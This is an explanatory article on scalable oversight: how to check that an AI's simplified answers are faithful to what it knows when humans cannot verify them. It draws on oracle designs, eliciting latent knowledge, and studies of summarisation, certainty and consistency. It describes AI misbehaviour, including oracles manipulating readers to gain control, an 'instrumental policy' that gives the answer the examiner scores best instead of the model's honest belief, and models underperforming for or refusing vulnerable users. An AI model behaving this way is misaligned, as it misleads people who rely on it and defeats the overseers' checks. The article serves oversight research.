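# Checking whether an AI's simplified answers are faithful when no human can verify them

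## Why a more knowledgeable system must simplify, and what makes a simplification faithful

People ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves, then act on the replies. For example, a doctor might ask whether a new drug is worth prescribing. The system draws on more trials and chemistry than the doctor could read in a year, and it replies in three sentences that leave almost everything out. If the system knows much more than any human expert, no one can compare the short version with the full one to check whether it is fair. Judging simplified answers is one of the harder problems in scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors.

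The *answerer* is the AI system, which knows more than the *questioner*, the person who needs the answer and cannot verify it directly. The *full account* is everything the answerer believes that bears on the question, whether or not a human could follow it. A *simplified answer* is a shorter or coarser statement meant to convey the full account to the questioner.

"Belief" is a loose word when applied to a machine, but it can usefully mean information that the system uses, whatever it says. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this sense with an example. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to carry information about the tampering, so it "knows" something that people watching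 the screen do not.

### The oracle and its dilemma

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain that designers who fear a powerful system confine it and leave it a single output channel. Even a perfectly confined oracle still affects what people do through its answers. A capable enough oracle with its own aims could use its answers to gain more control, for example by feigning benevolence or offering bribes.

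Stuart Armstrong describes two ways to stop an oracle from misleading people, each with a problem. Demanding strict accuracy may produce a list of atomic positions that nobody can use. Scoring the answer by its effect on the reader invites manipulation, because it rewards whatever produces that effect. Armstrong suggested giving the oracle the goal of making people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. That goal would require a reliable way to distinguish a person's beliefs from their values, and Armstrong expected it to remove only part of the risk.

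An accurate answer can be unusable because of its concepts as well as its length. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that a superintelligence would divide the world into different parts from the ones people see. People once did not know that they were made of cells. A more capable mind may make discoveries as basic as that and reason in terms of them, and its full account would then use concepts the questioner does not have. Shortening that account would not help, so somebody has to translate it and choose what to keep. Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that an oracle needs no goals because it "just" answers, since picking one response out of all the possible ones takes a criterion. Whether a simplified answer is faithful depends on that criterion.

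Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs that avoid manipulation even if the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape. In the counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with zero reward and only then read the answer. Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the answer, and *I* a variable equal to 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

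*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is an example. The oracle can earn only in cases where no one reads the answer, so it gains nothing by working on readers, and its best answer is the value it expects *F* to have if nobody sees the prediction.

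The qualification matters because publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which depended partly on the published forecast. A company that would have earned 6 with no published forecast earned 7.8 once the forecast of 6 was public. The network's error fell to zero on the unread forecasts but stayed above zero on the read ones.

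Their second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list of outputs that the operators have good reason to think harmless. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no".

Both designs gain safety by preventing the system from explaining freely. The counterfactual oracle can take only questions whose answers a machine can later score, and the low-bandwidth oracle cannot add that the question was a bad one to ask. Neither helps a person who doesn't know what to ask about. That person needs someone to write an explanation, which brings back the dilemma.

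### A drug that helps most patients

In an invented example, 90% of patients lack a certain gene variant, and a drug helps 80% of them. Of the 10% who carry the variant, the drug helps none and harms 30%. The system knows all this. A doctor choosing whom to treat asks it whether the drug works, and it answers, "It helps most patients."

That is true. Of 1,000 patients, 900 lack the variant and 720 of those benefit, which is 72% of the whole group. Count a benefit as +1 and a harm as −5, and compare the doctor who treats everybody with the doctor who tests for the variant and treats only non-carriers:

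| Policy | Helped, per 1,000 | Harmed, per 1,000 | Value per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 720 | 30 | (720 − 150) / 1,000 = 0.57 |
| Treat only non-carriers | 720 | 0 | 720 / 1,000 = 0.72 |

The omission causes an average loss of 0.15 per patient, ignoring the price of the test. Adding five words, "test for the variant first", removes this loss, and the longer answer is worth following if the test costs less than 0.15 per patient in the same units. The average hides the fact that the whole loss falls on carriers, who each lose 1.5 in expectation (30% of 5) when treated.

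The doctor probably has nothing at hand that would expose the problem. An ordinary trial that did not record the variant would show 72% of patients helped and 3% harmed, and the short answer fits those figures.

### Two policies for answering

An *honest reporter* answers a question by putting what it believes about the question into the questioner's terms. It may leave things out, and its beliefs about the world may be wrong.

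The alternative is to give whatever answer will score best with the examiner, true or not. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the *instrumental policy*. In the passage quoted in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, he imagines designers who reward a model for correct answers where they can check, and for plausible and consistent answers where they cannot. The designers can compute that score for any answer, so a model can learn just to output whichever answer scores best.

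In the drug example, if the examiner has only the ordinary trial's results, "it helps most patients" gets full marks. The instrumental policy stops there or adds whatever else the examiner will like, while an honest reporter would mention the variant if it had room for one more clause. The two policies give word-for-word identical answers about matters the examiner can look up, but they differ exactly where the examiner is ignorant or mistaken, which is where the questioner needed help.

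Researchers disagree about how likely each policy is to arise. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports that many optimists in machine learning expect some strategy to yield smart models that report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the score, while many alignment researchers doubt the whole project. A later section discusses why training on checks may itself produce the instrumental policy.

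The two policies differ in faithfulness, which is separate from truth. An answer is true if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches what the answerer believes about the world. If later research shows that the gene variant was a statistical accident, the advice to "test for the variant first" was false but still faithful. An answerer who believes the drug is useless, but recommends it because the examiner likes hopeful answers, is being unfaithful even if the drug turns out to work and the answer is therefore true. The questioner ultimately wants truth, but faithful answers at least let them benefit from everything the system knows and treat its remaining errors as ordinary errors.

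Explainability research, which tries to make the workings of AI models intelligible, uses "faithful" differently. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful when it reflects the model's underlying computation. Sun distinguishes this from plausibility (it seems understandable to people) and utility (it helps them reach their goals), and assumes that explanations are inherently simplified and may be imprecise. The doctor mostly needs to know the answerer's beliefs about the drug, and the answerer could report those completely honestly without explaining the computation behind them.

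### Where simplification becomes misrepresentation

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, distinguish acceptable from unacceptable simplification more explicitly than most. They write about AI systems that explain recommendations to practitioners such as nurses, and separate five qualities of an explanation: plausibility to the user, fidelity to the evidence it claims to represent, truthfulness about external facts, agreement with accepted professional knowledge, and usefulness for the decision. Fidelity needs a *reference object*, a definite thing for the explanation to be faithful to, which for them is either the decision model being explained or the source evidence.

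Given a reference object, Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to leave out detail, which makes it less complete but still faithful as long as what remains is true. It may also describe the object more coarsely if it keeps the structure that matters for the decision and makes clear that it is approximate. They never allow it to assert reasons or causal relations that the object does not support, which they count as misrepresentation. As the stakes rise, they permit less reduction and require stricter verification. Domain experts and the deploying organisation, not the system, decide which factors an explanation must always mention.

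The distinction comes from conceptual argument and interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, so it is a careful proposal without experimental support. Applying it to the oracle requires comparing the answer with the answerer's beliefs instead of with a document or a decision model. The rule still works after this change, but the drug example reveals a weakness. "It helps most patients" is true, so under the rule on omission it is merely incomplete. Catching the omission then depends on whether some expert listed gene variants among the factors to mention, and where the answerer knows more than the experts, nobody may have thought to include them.

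The table compares several candidate answers and gives the drawback of each. The last column assumes the doctor takes the answer at face value.

| Kind of change | What the doctor hears | Does the answerer believe it? | Loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless omission | "It helps most patients; test for the variant first" (no chemistry) | Yes | 0 |
| Costly omission | "It helps most patients" | Yes | 0.15 |
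| Coarser restatement | "It helps about seven in ten; test for the variant first" | Yes, as an approximation | 0 |
| Misleading emphasis | "Only three patients in a hundred come to harm" | Yes | 0.15 |
| False assertion | "It harms no one" | No | 0.15 |
| False assertion with a good result | "It kills every carrier, so test first" | No | 0 |

The line about three patients in a hundred is correct, since 10% of patients face a 30% risk of serious harm and the rest face none. But it suggests a small risk that everyone shares. A doctor who would never accept a 30% chance of serious harm for an identifiable patient might accept a 3% chance for the whole group.

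A simplified answer can also lead to a worse decision by overstating certainty. Suppose the answerer in the example is only 30% confident that the drug harms carriers of the variant, and otherwise expects them to respond like everyone else. Treating a carrier is then worth 0.3 × (−1.5) + 0.7 × 0.8 = +0.11, so the doctor should give the drug. If the simplified answer changes "may harm carriers" to "harms carriers", the doctor withholds it and each carrier loses 0.11 on average. Above about 35% confidence, the doctor should withhold the drug anyway, so dropping "may" doesn't change this decision. But it still tells the doctor something stronger than the answerer believes, and the doctor may rely on that false certainty in later decisions.

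### A working definition

One can combine the two things the table tracks. Call a simplified answer *faithful* if

1. it asserts nothing that the answerer disbelieves, and
2. a reader who acts on it loses at most a stated amount, by the answerer's own beliefs, compared with acting on the full account.

In symbols, let *V*(*a*) be the value of an action *a*, using the questioner's valuation of outcomes and the answerer's probabilities. If the full account would lead to the action *a*<sub>full</sub> and the simplified answer leads to *a*<sub>simple</sub>, the second condition is

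*V*(*a*<sub>full</sub>) − *V*(*a*<sub>simple</sub>) ≤ ε,

where ε is the tolerance. For "it helps most patients" the left side is 0.72 − 0.57 = 0.15, so the answer fails at a tolerance of 0.1 and passes at 0.2. This is one proposal. The field has no settled standard, and other definitions could weigh the reader's understanding as well as the reader's decisions.

Each condition excludes some simplifications that the other allows. "It kills every carrier, so test first" is false but leads to the best available decision, so only the first condition excludes it. Only the second can exclude "It helps most patients", which contains no falsehood. The second condition also covers answers that mislead as a whole even though every part is true, a problem that arises again when a system's report is split into parts.

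A weakness of this definition is that its verdict depends on the questioner's values and situation. If the harm counts as −1 instead of −5, the same omission produces a loss of 0.03. For someone who already knows she carries the variant, "it helps most patients" may produce a loss of 1.5. A system that answers the public therefore has no single loss to compute. It must either guess which decision the questioner faces or give answers that work tolerably well for most of the decisions people might face.

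A worse difficulty is that the second condition depends on what the reader *does*. To satisfy it on purpose, an answerer has to predict the reader's reactions, which partly brings back Armstrong's second horn. The damage is limited because answers are scored on the outcomes the answerer expects, as the questioner values them, and not on approval. Still, a true and horrifying story about one carrier, told to frighten the doctor into testing, would pass both conditions. Some people will want a third condition to rule this out, but it is hard to write down.

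Both conditions also refer to the answerer's beliefs, which the questioner cannot see. So the definition specifies what a check would have to establish but provides no way to establish it.

### What current models do when they simplify

Experimenters work around this last difficulty by using a document in place of the full account. They give a model a research abstract or a medical record, ask for a shorter or plainer version, and compare it with the original. The results measure only fidelity to the text, and a model could depart from the text because it has learned something that contradicts it. But they still show what goes wrong when everyone can see the original.

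Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways of widening a conclusion: dropping a quantifier, such as changing "some patients" to "patients"; changing the past tense ("was safe") to the present ("is safe"); and turning a finding into a recommendation. One source reported that two particular weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and it specified most details of their other treatment. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as safe and effective for that group but omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

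Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a widened conclusion of one of these kinds. The summaries contained far more, and a request to avoid inaccuracies usually made things worse:

| Summaries with a generalised conclusion, out of 100 | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
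| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the AI summaries of full articles with expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions, but the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The experts were writing for other experts, so summaries written by a press office might have generalised more than theirs did.

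These counts need careful interpretation because they measure broadening relative to the original wording, whether or not the broader claim was justified. A change of tense, for example, is often harmless. Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised in 40 cases, compared with 20 in the originals. That difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.064), so the result does not establish that the model's summaries are faithful. All ten models are also now out of date.

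In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether a missing quantifier changes what readers take away, using 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Participants rated 18 research conclusions, each written as a bare generic ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge. On a five-point scale of how widely the generics applied, psychologists rated them 0.32 lower than laypeople did and biomedical researchers 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.25 and 0.53 higher.

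When a scientist writes "the drug helps patients" with the usual exceptions in mind, some lay readers will assume fewer exceptions, and a model may interpret the sentence more broadly still. Peters and colleagues also asked how a significant, medium-sized result should be reported. Only 6% of the human participants chose the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, often with the explanation that it was easier for non-experts to interpret. The differences in rating are modest, and the questions did not fully separate how broad a claim sounds from how broad the reader believes the finding to be. Even so, the differences are enough to show that how much a simplified answer loses depends on who reads it as well as on its wording.

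In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and measured how often the expressed certainty changed. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause. When the models put radiology findings into plain language for patients, certainty changed in 12.5% to 26.8% of sentences, depending on the model. When they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, it changed in 44% to 75%. For most models, increases in certainty were 1.5 to 2 times as common as decreases.

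Using a larger model did not eliminate the problem. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest Claude model in the test, shifted 55.7% of the news rewrites and 27.4% of the medical paraphrases, compared with 74.8% and 29.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on news than the smallest model in its family. Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase, and 40% after five rounds of paraphrasing its own output.

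Instructions helped somewhat. When told to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the models changed the certainty in 41.9% of news rewrites on average, down from 64.3%. The instruction about certainty roughly balanced upward and downward errors, so the average certainty was about right. That doesn't help a patient who reads a single sentence, because about 40% of individual sentences were still wrong.

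The study used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, as the judge. Belem and colleagues compared it with 129 human annotators and found that it tracked the human consensus better than the average annotator did. But the annotators agreed with each other only weakly, so the direction of the bias is more certain than any single percentage. The rates were lower in whole documents, at 2% to 5% for radiology reports, but the researchers had not yet validated the method behind those figures to the same standard.

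The two lines of work have produced conflicting results on one proposed remedy, setting the temperature (the randomness of the output) to zero. Peters and Chin-Yee found that this cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that it raised certainty distortion by 9% to 20%. Both may be right, because the models and measures differ, so a user who lowers the temperature to reduce one distortion may increase the other.

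A model that strengthens "may cause" to "causes" could be reporting its own, firmer opinion, in which case the rewrite would misstate the source but still reflect the model's belief. Belem and colleagues also tested this possibility by eliciting each model's stance on the scientific claims and comparing it with the shifts in its rewrites. They found no meaningful correlation (a rank correlation of about −0.1), which counts against this explanation. They suggest that models may instead have picked up writing conventions from journalism or acquired a preference for decisive answers in later training, but they have not established either.

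Omission is harder to measure, since a checker has to notice what is absent. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports a test on 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Software compared each summary with the patient's record and ranked ten candidate omissions, which two board-certified clinicians judged independently. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, with an average of 2.84 per summary. With the same records, a rival checker built on a language model found an omission confirmed by both clinicians in only 12 summaries. The clinicians often disagreed, with at least one accepting 141 of the 250 candidates but both accepting only 71. "Clinically meaningful" is also a weaker standard than "would have changed the treatment", so the figures can't be converted into a loss like the drug's 0.15. The software and the clinicians could also consult the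 patient's record, but a doctor who hears "it helps most patients" from an oracle has no record to search.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that language models have largely solved summarisation. The evidence for that view is that people often prefer AI summaries to human ones, that AI summaries contain fewer unsupported statements, and that language models acting as judges rate them higher. But these judges can favour whichever text comes first, or text like their own. Human summarisers also often add outside context on purpose, and a crude count of unsupported statements does not distinguish this from fabrication.

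Readers' preference for AI summaries is compatible with everything above, because confident general statements are pleasant to read. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding as well as preference. Fifty lay readers each read three expert-written plain-language summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first put questions to a chatbot and then read a summary that the AI system had tailored to those questions. They answered comprehension questions better after the tailored summaries and rated those summaries more highly. The tailored condition always came second, and the conversation gave readers extra exposure to the material, so the tailoring may not explain all of the difference. The study also found that methods of personalising a summary can raise the risk of fabricated content and of reinforcing what the reader already believed.

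Chan and colleagues also asked the readers how faithful to the scientific abstract each summary seemed. They treated the answers only as a measure of perceived faithfulness, and separately checked how well each summary actually agreed with the abstract.

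## Asking for the same answer at several levels of detail

Someone who doubts a short answer can ask for a longer one and compare the two. No one can see the answerer's beliefs directly, but its longer answers can partly replace the abstracts and medical records that experimenters use for comparison. Each question has to go to a *fresh copy* of the answerer, one with no memory of the other questions or answers. Otherwise the long answer will probably just expand the short one, and the two will agree whatever the answerer believes.

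1. Ask one fresh copy for a one-sentence answer, another for a one-page answer, and another for an answer that would satisfy an expert.
2. Check that each coarser answer follows from the next finer one. Anyone who accepts the page should have to accept the sentence.
3. List what appears only in the finer answer, and ask whether each item would change what the questioner does. An item that would is a candidate for a misleading omission.

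For the drug in the earlier example, the sentence is "It helps most patients." An honest reporter writing a full page would probably mention the gene variant. The sentence still follows from the page, so it passes step 2, but the variant comes up in step 3. A doctor who reads about the variant will test for it, which recovers the loss of 0.15 per patient. The expert answer might add the enzyme that the variant disables, but this doesn't change who should get the drug, so the doctor doesn't need it.

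The check works here only because the page mentions the variant. An answerer that leaves the variant out at every length passes.

Software can help with step 3. *InfoLossQA* (2024) describes a system that compares a simplified text with its original and writes questions that can be answered from the original but not from the simplified text. It also answers them in plain language. For the drug, one such question would be "What happens to patients who carry the variant?"

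### Levels that the questioner cannot read

The doctor can compare the sentence with the page but may not follow the expert answer, and a very capable system could write answers that no human can follow. A chain of checkers solves part of this problem, because each checker, human or AI, compares two adjacent levels and needs to understand only those two. The doctor compares the sentence with the page, a pharmacologist compares the next pair, and AI systems compare the pairs that no human can follow.

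Suppose there are five such steps, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that step *i* hides an error that its checker misses. Then

P(at least one hidden error) ≤ *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>5</sub>.

If each *p*<sub>i</sub> is at most 2%, the probability that the five-step chain contains an undetected error is at most 10%. This bound holds even if the checkers often make mistakes on the same questions. If their mistakes are independent and each *p*<sub>i</sub> is exactly 2%, the probability is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6%. With 50 steps, the bound reaches 100% and is useless.

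The 2% miss rate is hard to establish. A checker may miss 2% of the errors in a test set but far more of the errors in answers that a system has optimised to get past checkers. At the finest levels of detail, no human can grade the test set. The bound also doesn't cover whether the finest written answer matches the full account.

Even a chain with no hidden errors can lose a lot if each checker tolerates a small loss. In the table, the advice about testing weakens a little at each step, and each step leaves another fifth of the carriers untested. As before, the values don't include the price of the test.

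| Advice, from finest to coarsest | Carriers tested | Value per patient |
|---|---|---|
| "Test every patient" | 100% | 0.72 |
| "Test nearly every patient" | 80% | 0.69 |
| "Test most patients" | 60% | 0.66 |
| "Test patients with a family history of bad reactions" | 40% | 0.63 |
| "Test if there is a special reason" | 20% | 0.60 |
| "It helps most patients" | 0% | 0.57 |

If each of five steps loses 0.03, checkers who tolerate that much will pass every step, but the total loss will be 0.15. To keep the total to 0.1 or less, each checker would have to reject any loss above 0.02, and probably no one could judge wording that finely. The checker at the top also can't see what earlier steps removed.

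Small changes add up fastest when they all go in the same direction. When Belem and colleagues had radiology findings paraphrased repeatedly, the findings grew more certain. Decreases in certainty stayed roughly flat over the five rounds, so they did not cancel the increases. With scientific findings, most of the distortion came in the first rewrite, and it then levelled off. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words, which may have left more for later rounds to remove. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports a similar build-up when models translate a text back and forth, with more distortion in longer chains and often in those with more languages or models. Nobody checked the intermediate texts in these experiments, so the results show how much distortion checkers would have to catch.

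### Telling contradictions from omissions and chance

Fresh copies rarely produce matching text, so a checker has to sort the differences before drawing any conclusion.

| Difference | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "It harms no one" and "It harms 30% of carriers" | Treat at least one answer as false |
| Loss of detail | "It helps most patients" and a page that mentions the variant | Ask whether the detail changes the decision |
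| Random variation | Two copies write a page each, and only one mentions the variant | Repeat each request several times |

Some answers only seem to contradict each other. For example, "three patients in a hundred come to harm" and "30% come to harm" can both be true if the first covers all patients and the second covers only carriers.

Ruling out random variation takes more work because the doctor needs several answers at each level. If the answerer mentions the variant in half of its one-page answers, one page can easily omit it by chance, but five pages will all omit it only about once in 32 tries. If none of ten short answers mention the variant and nine of ten pages do, the length of the answer probably explains the difference. If the variant appears in four of ten pages and five of ten expert answers, the difference between levels could easily be chance. The doctor still has reason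 to worry, because about half of the answers at both levels leave out something that affects treatment.

The model has to answer each time without access to its earlier answers. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* put the same questions to chatbots repeatedly, at first with their memory feature on. This made the answers artificially consistent across sessions, so the feature had to be turned off. A model can also look inconsistent just because it ignored the requested format. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which covers ten frontier models, excludes cases without a usable answer from its consistency score.

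### Whether longer answers contain the shorter ones

The check assumes that a more detailed answer contains everything in a less detailed one, plus more. Current models often don't write that way. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) reports a test in which models answered 98 scientific questions in five versions, from one for a college student to one for a senior researcher. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the model, the text got longer at every step for 77% to 100% of the questions, but the number of separate facts rose at every step for only 14% to 43%. Some of the extra length came from explaining terms in simpler words.

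With more widely spaced audiences, from a child to an expert, the range for facts improved to 36–51%. Even these figures overstate how well the method would work for checking faithfulness. A single prompt produced all five versions, and separate copies of the model would probably give less consistent ones. A count of facts also can't show whether the longer answer repeats the facts in the shorter one.

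Asking for an expert answer can remove basic information. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models four questions about quitting smoking, each time with a sentence describing the user, and counted how many of seven kinds of fact appeared. Five of the six models gave fewer facts to self-described experts than to novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, averaging 2.74 facts for experts and 4.17 for novices. The models may have left out the basics because experts would be expected to know them. The count relied on matching phrases, and the invented users differed in occupation and smoking history as well as expertise, so the cause is uncertain.

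A checker who treats the expert answer as complete would flag correct facts in the simple answer as unsupported if the expert answer left them out. It seems safer to ask for "everything that belongs in a one-page answer, plus the technical detail" than for "an answer for an expert".

Yousefi and colleagues tried a related remedy they call a factual floor, an instruction listing core facts that every user should receive. On the three questions that were not about pregnancy, it raised Claude Sonnet's average from 3.71 facts to 5.08 but lowered Grok 4.3's from 6.14 to 5.53, partly because Grok's answers became much shorter. Somebody also has to write the list, and nobody can list facts that only the AI could supply.

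When two levels conflict, the longer answer may be the wrong one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small open models on 3,000 facts, requesting each fact once in a short answer of its own and once in a long answer covering five facts. The short and long answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of the facts, and every model got both wrong more often than both right. When only one was right, it was usually the short one. Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. In medical simplification, however, *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) describes a persistent trade-off in which more readable text tends to be less accurate.

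Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, also found a lower share of correct statements in longer answers, mainly because models exhausted their reliable knowledge. Stronger models have more knowledge, so the percentages for small models will not apply to them. But their accuracy could still fall with length on topics where they have little reliable knowledge, and questioners often ask for more detail on those topics.

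### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

A request for a simple answer often reveals something about the reader, and models may respond to that as well as to the request. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this on GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The right option for each question was the same for every reader.

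All three models were less accurate for users with less formal education on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On science exam questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% with no biography. It answered some of the refused questions correctly for other users, so the refusals can't all be due to a lack of knowledge.

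These models are long out of date, but newer ones also adjust their answers to the user. Yousefi and colleagues found that all six models they tested named prescription drugs for quitting smoking less often to teenagers than to adults. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to middle-aged users. Part of this gap is sensible because US guidance does not recommend the drugs for minors, but a model could name a drug and explain that it isn't recommended for them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on about 191,000 variants of real writing requests and found that response quality differed substantially between requests in the least and most fluent English.

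Readability scores are a poor way to detect the loss of technical content. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 500 questions, many at graduate level, with and without a mention of the user's disability. When the user mentioned being blind and using a screen reader, one model's explanation of the Higgs boson lost nearly all its equations and relied on metaphors such as an "invisible medium". Screen readers can handle properly formatted mathematics, so the user didn't need this change. On average, mentioning a disability lowered the reading level of the answers by less than one school grade on a standard readability formula. Physics answers lost the most technical content but had one of the smallest changes in readability.

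The size of the loss in that study is harder to judge. Its main content measures cannot fall below zero, so random differences between two answers to the same user would also count as a loss. Judging the loss fairly requires comparing it with the differences between repeated answers to one user, which the level check also requires.

A questioner can use this sensitivity as a test by asking the same question three times, as a patient, a doctor and a pharmacologist. If only the answer for the pharmacologist mentions the variant, the questioner learns that the AI had the information but left it out of the other two answers.

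### What contradiction and agreement show

If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one number is wrong, and we can tell without waiting for the event. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to systems whose answers people may be unable to grade. They tested a chess program's evaluations of positions and moves, forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and models that predicted human rights violations or made bail decisions. They found clear logical inconsistencies in all three areas. Inconsistencies were rare on ordinary chess positions, but a search designed to find them turned up many more.

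*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that consistency is all anyone can establish without a ground truth. Its logic applies only to factual questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so it would not work directly on prose.

If answers at different levels of detail contradict each other, at least one is false or doesn't express what the AI believes. The contradiction doesn't show which one, or whether the cause was deception, a guess or a slip. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because false answers can also be consistent with each other. Even fresh copies of the AI can give the same false answer without communicating. Under the instrumental policy, copies that face the same examiner will all leave out a variant that the examiner has never heard of.

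Suppose an honest reporter passes the level check 95% of the time and an instrumental policy passes 90% of the time. If a questioner starts at even odds, a pass should make them 51% confident that the answerer is honest, and a fail should make them 33% confident. These rates are invented, but a pass is weak evidence whenever the two policies pass about equally often. Training a system to be consistent could bring their pass rates even closer, as a later section explains.

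Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often consistent answers are wrong. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then changed the questions in ten ways, such as rewording them, reordering the options or translating them. They called an answer consistent if its agreement score was at least 0.8, where 1 means that all versions of the question got the same answer.

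| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistency was a useful warning because it came with about four times the usual error rate, but the original answer was still right in two-thirds of the inconsistent cases. Consistency was weaker evidence that an answer was right, since the error rate was 8.7% overall and 5.8% among consistent answers. The consistent group contained 60% of all the errors, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer to every version, so requiring perfect agreement removed few of them. These were ordinary mistakes on exam questions, and a system deliberately keeping to a false story might be even more consistent.

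In other results, the relation between consistency and accuracy ranges from almost none to very close. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites a test on TruthfulQA in which consistency under paraphrase had little or no correlation with accuracy. That makes sense for questions about misconceptions, because a model that has learned a popular error will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

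At the other extreme, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reported that stability accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy. Four models estimated the total playing time in eight sports leagues, answering each question five times. But stability and average accuracy were calculated from the same five answers, so one bad answer among four good ones lowered both, which produced part of the correlation. The worst exceptions involved obscure leagues, and in some of these a model didn't know how many games the league had played and guessed too high every time.

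### Adding detail until the answer can be reconstructed

The level check is easiest to evaluate when the full account is short and known. Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) created such a case in *Evolving Explanations* using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. The formula serves as the full account. One copy of the small language model Llama 3 8B explained the formula in words. Another copy, with different instructions, read the explanation and tried to reconstruct the formula. Software then compared the outputs of the original and reconstructed formulas at 200 inputs. An explanation passed if the outputs never differed by more than 2% of the data's standard deviation.

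The explainer began with the least detailed of five levels and moved up after each failure:

1. the overall trend;
2. the individual terms and the direction of their effects;
3. the relative size of the effects;
4. nonlinear effects and interactions;
5. a full mathematical account, term by term.

Mayrhuber and colleagues ran this procedure 250 times across five datasets, and 84% of the runs eventually passed. Of all the runs, 57.2% had passed by the level that names individual terms, and 70.4% had passed by the level that adds relative sizes. The pass rate ranged from 62% on one standard test problem to 100% on another, where the formula was the product of two variables. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

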